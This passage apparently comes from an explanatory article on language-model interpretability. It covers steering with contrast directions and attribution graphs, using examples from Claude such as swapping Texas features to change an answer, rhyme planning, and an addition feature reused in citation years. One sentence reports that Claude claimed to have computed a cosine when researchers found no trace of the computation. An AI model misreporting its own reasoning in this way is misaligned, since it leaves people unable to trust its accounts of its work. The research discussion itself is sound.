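Directions taken from contrasting prompts have also been the easiest way to steer a model, if researchers know what they want to change. Tracing can reveal an intermediate step that they might not have considered. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. A researcher who has seen this step could also try to produce the same change with a direction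 taken from contrasting prompts about the two states.

Low-level analysis has been most useful for exposing wrong explanations, including the researchers' own. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude writes rhyming verse without planning how a line will end, but they found features for "rabbit" active before the model began a line ending in that word. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In another test, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation. This evidence is weaker than the changed rhyme because their method misses much of what the model does and could have missed the calculation.

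Neither level has a clear advantage in generalising to new inputs. The linear probe for harmful intent worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, while the components found in Chinchilla did not work well when the format changed. But the Anthropic researchers found that one of Claude's features for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in citations of scientific papers. In one citation, the volume number was 36 and the journal's first volume would have appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. Someone studying only the model's answers to arithmetic questions would have had little reason to look at citations.

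Each attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues point out that to find the general method, researchers have often had to compare many sums and recognise a pattern, such as a helix, that isn't visible in any single sum.
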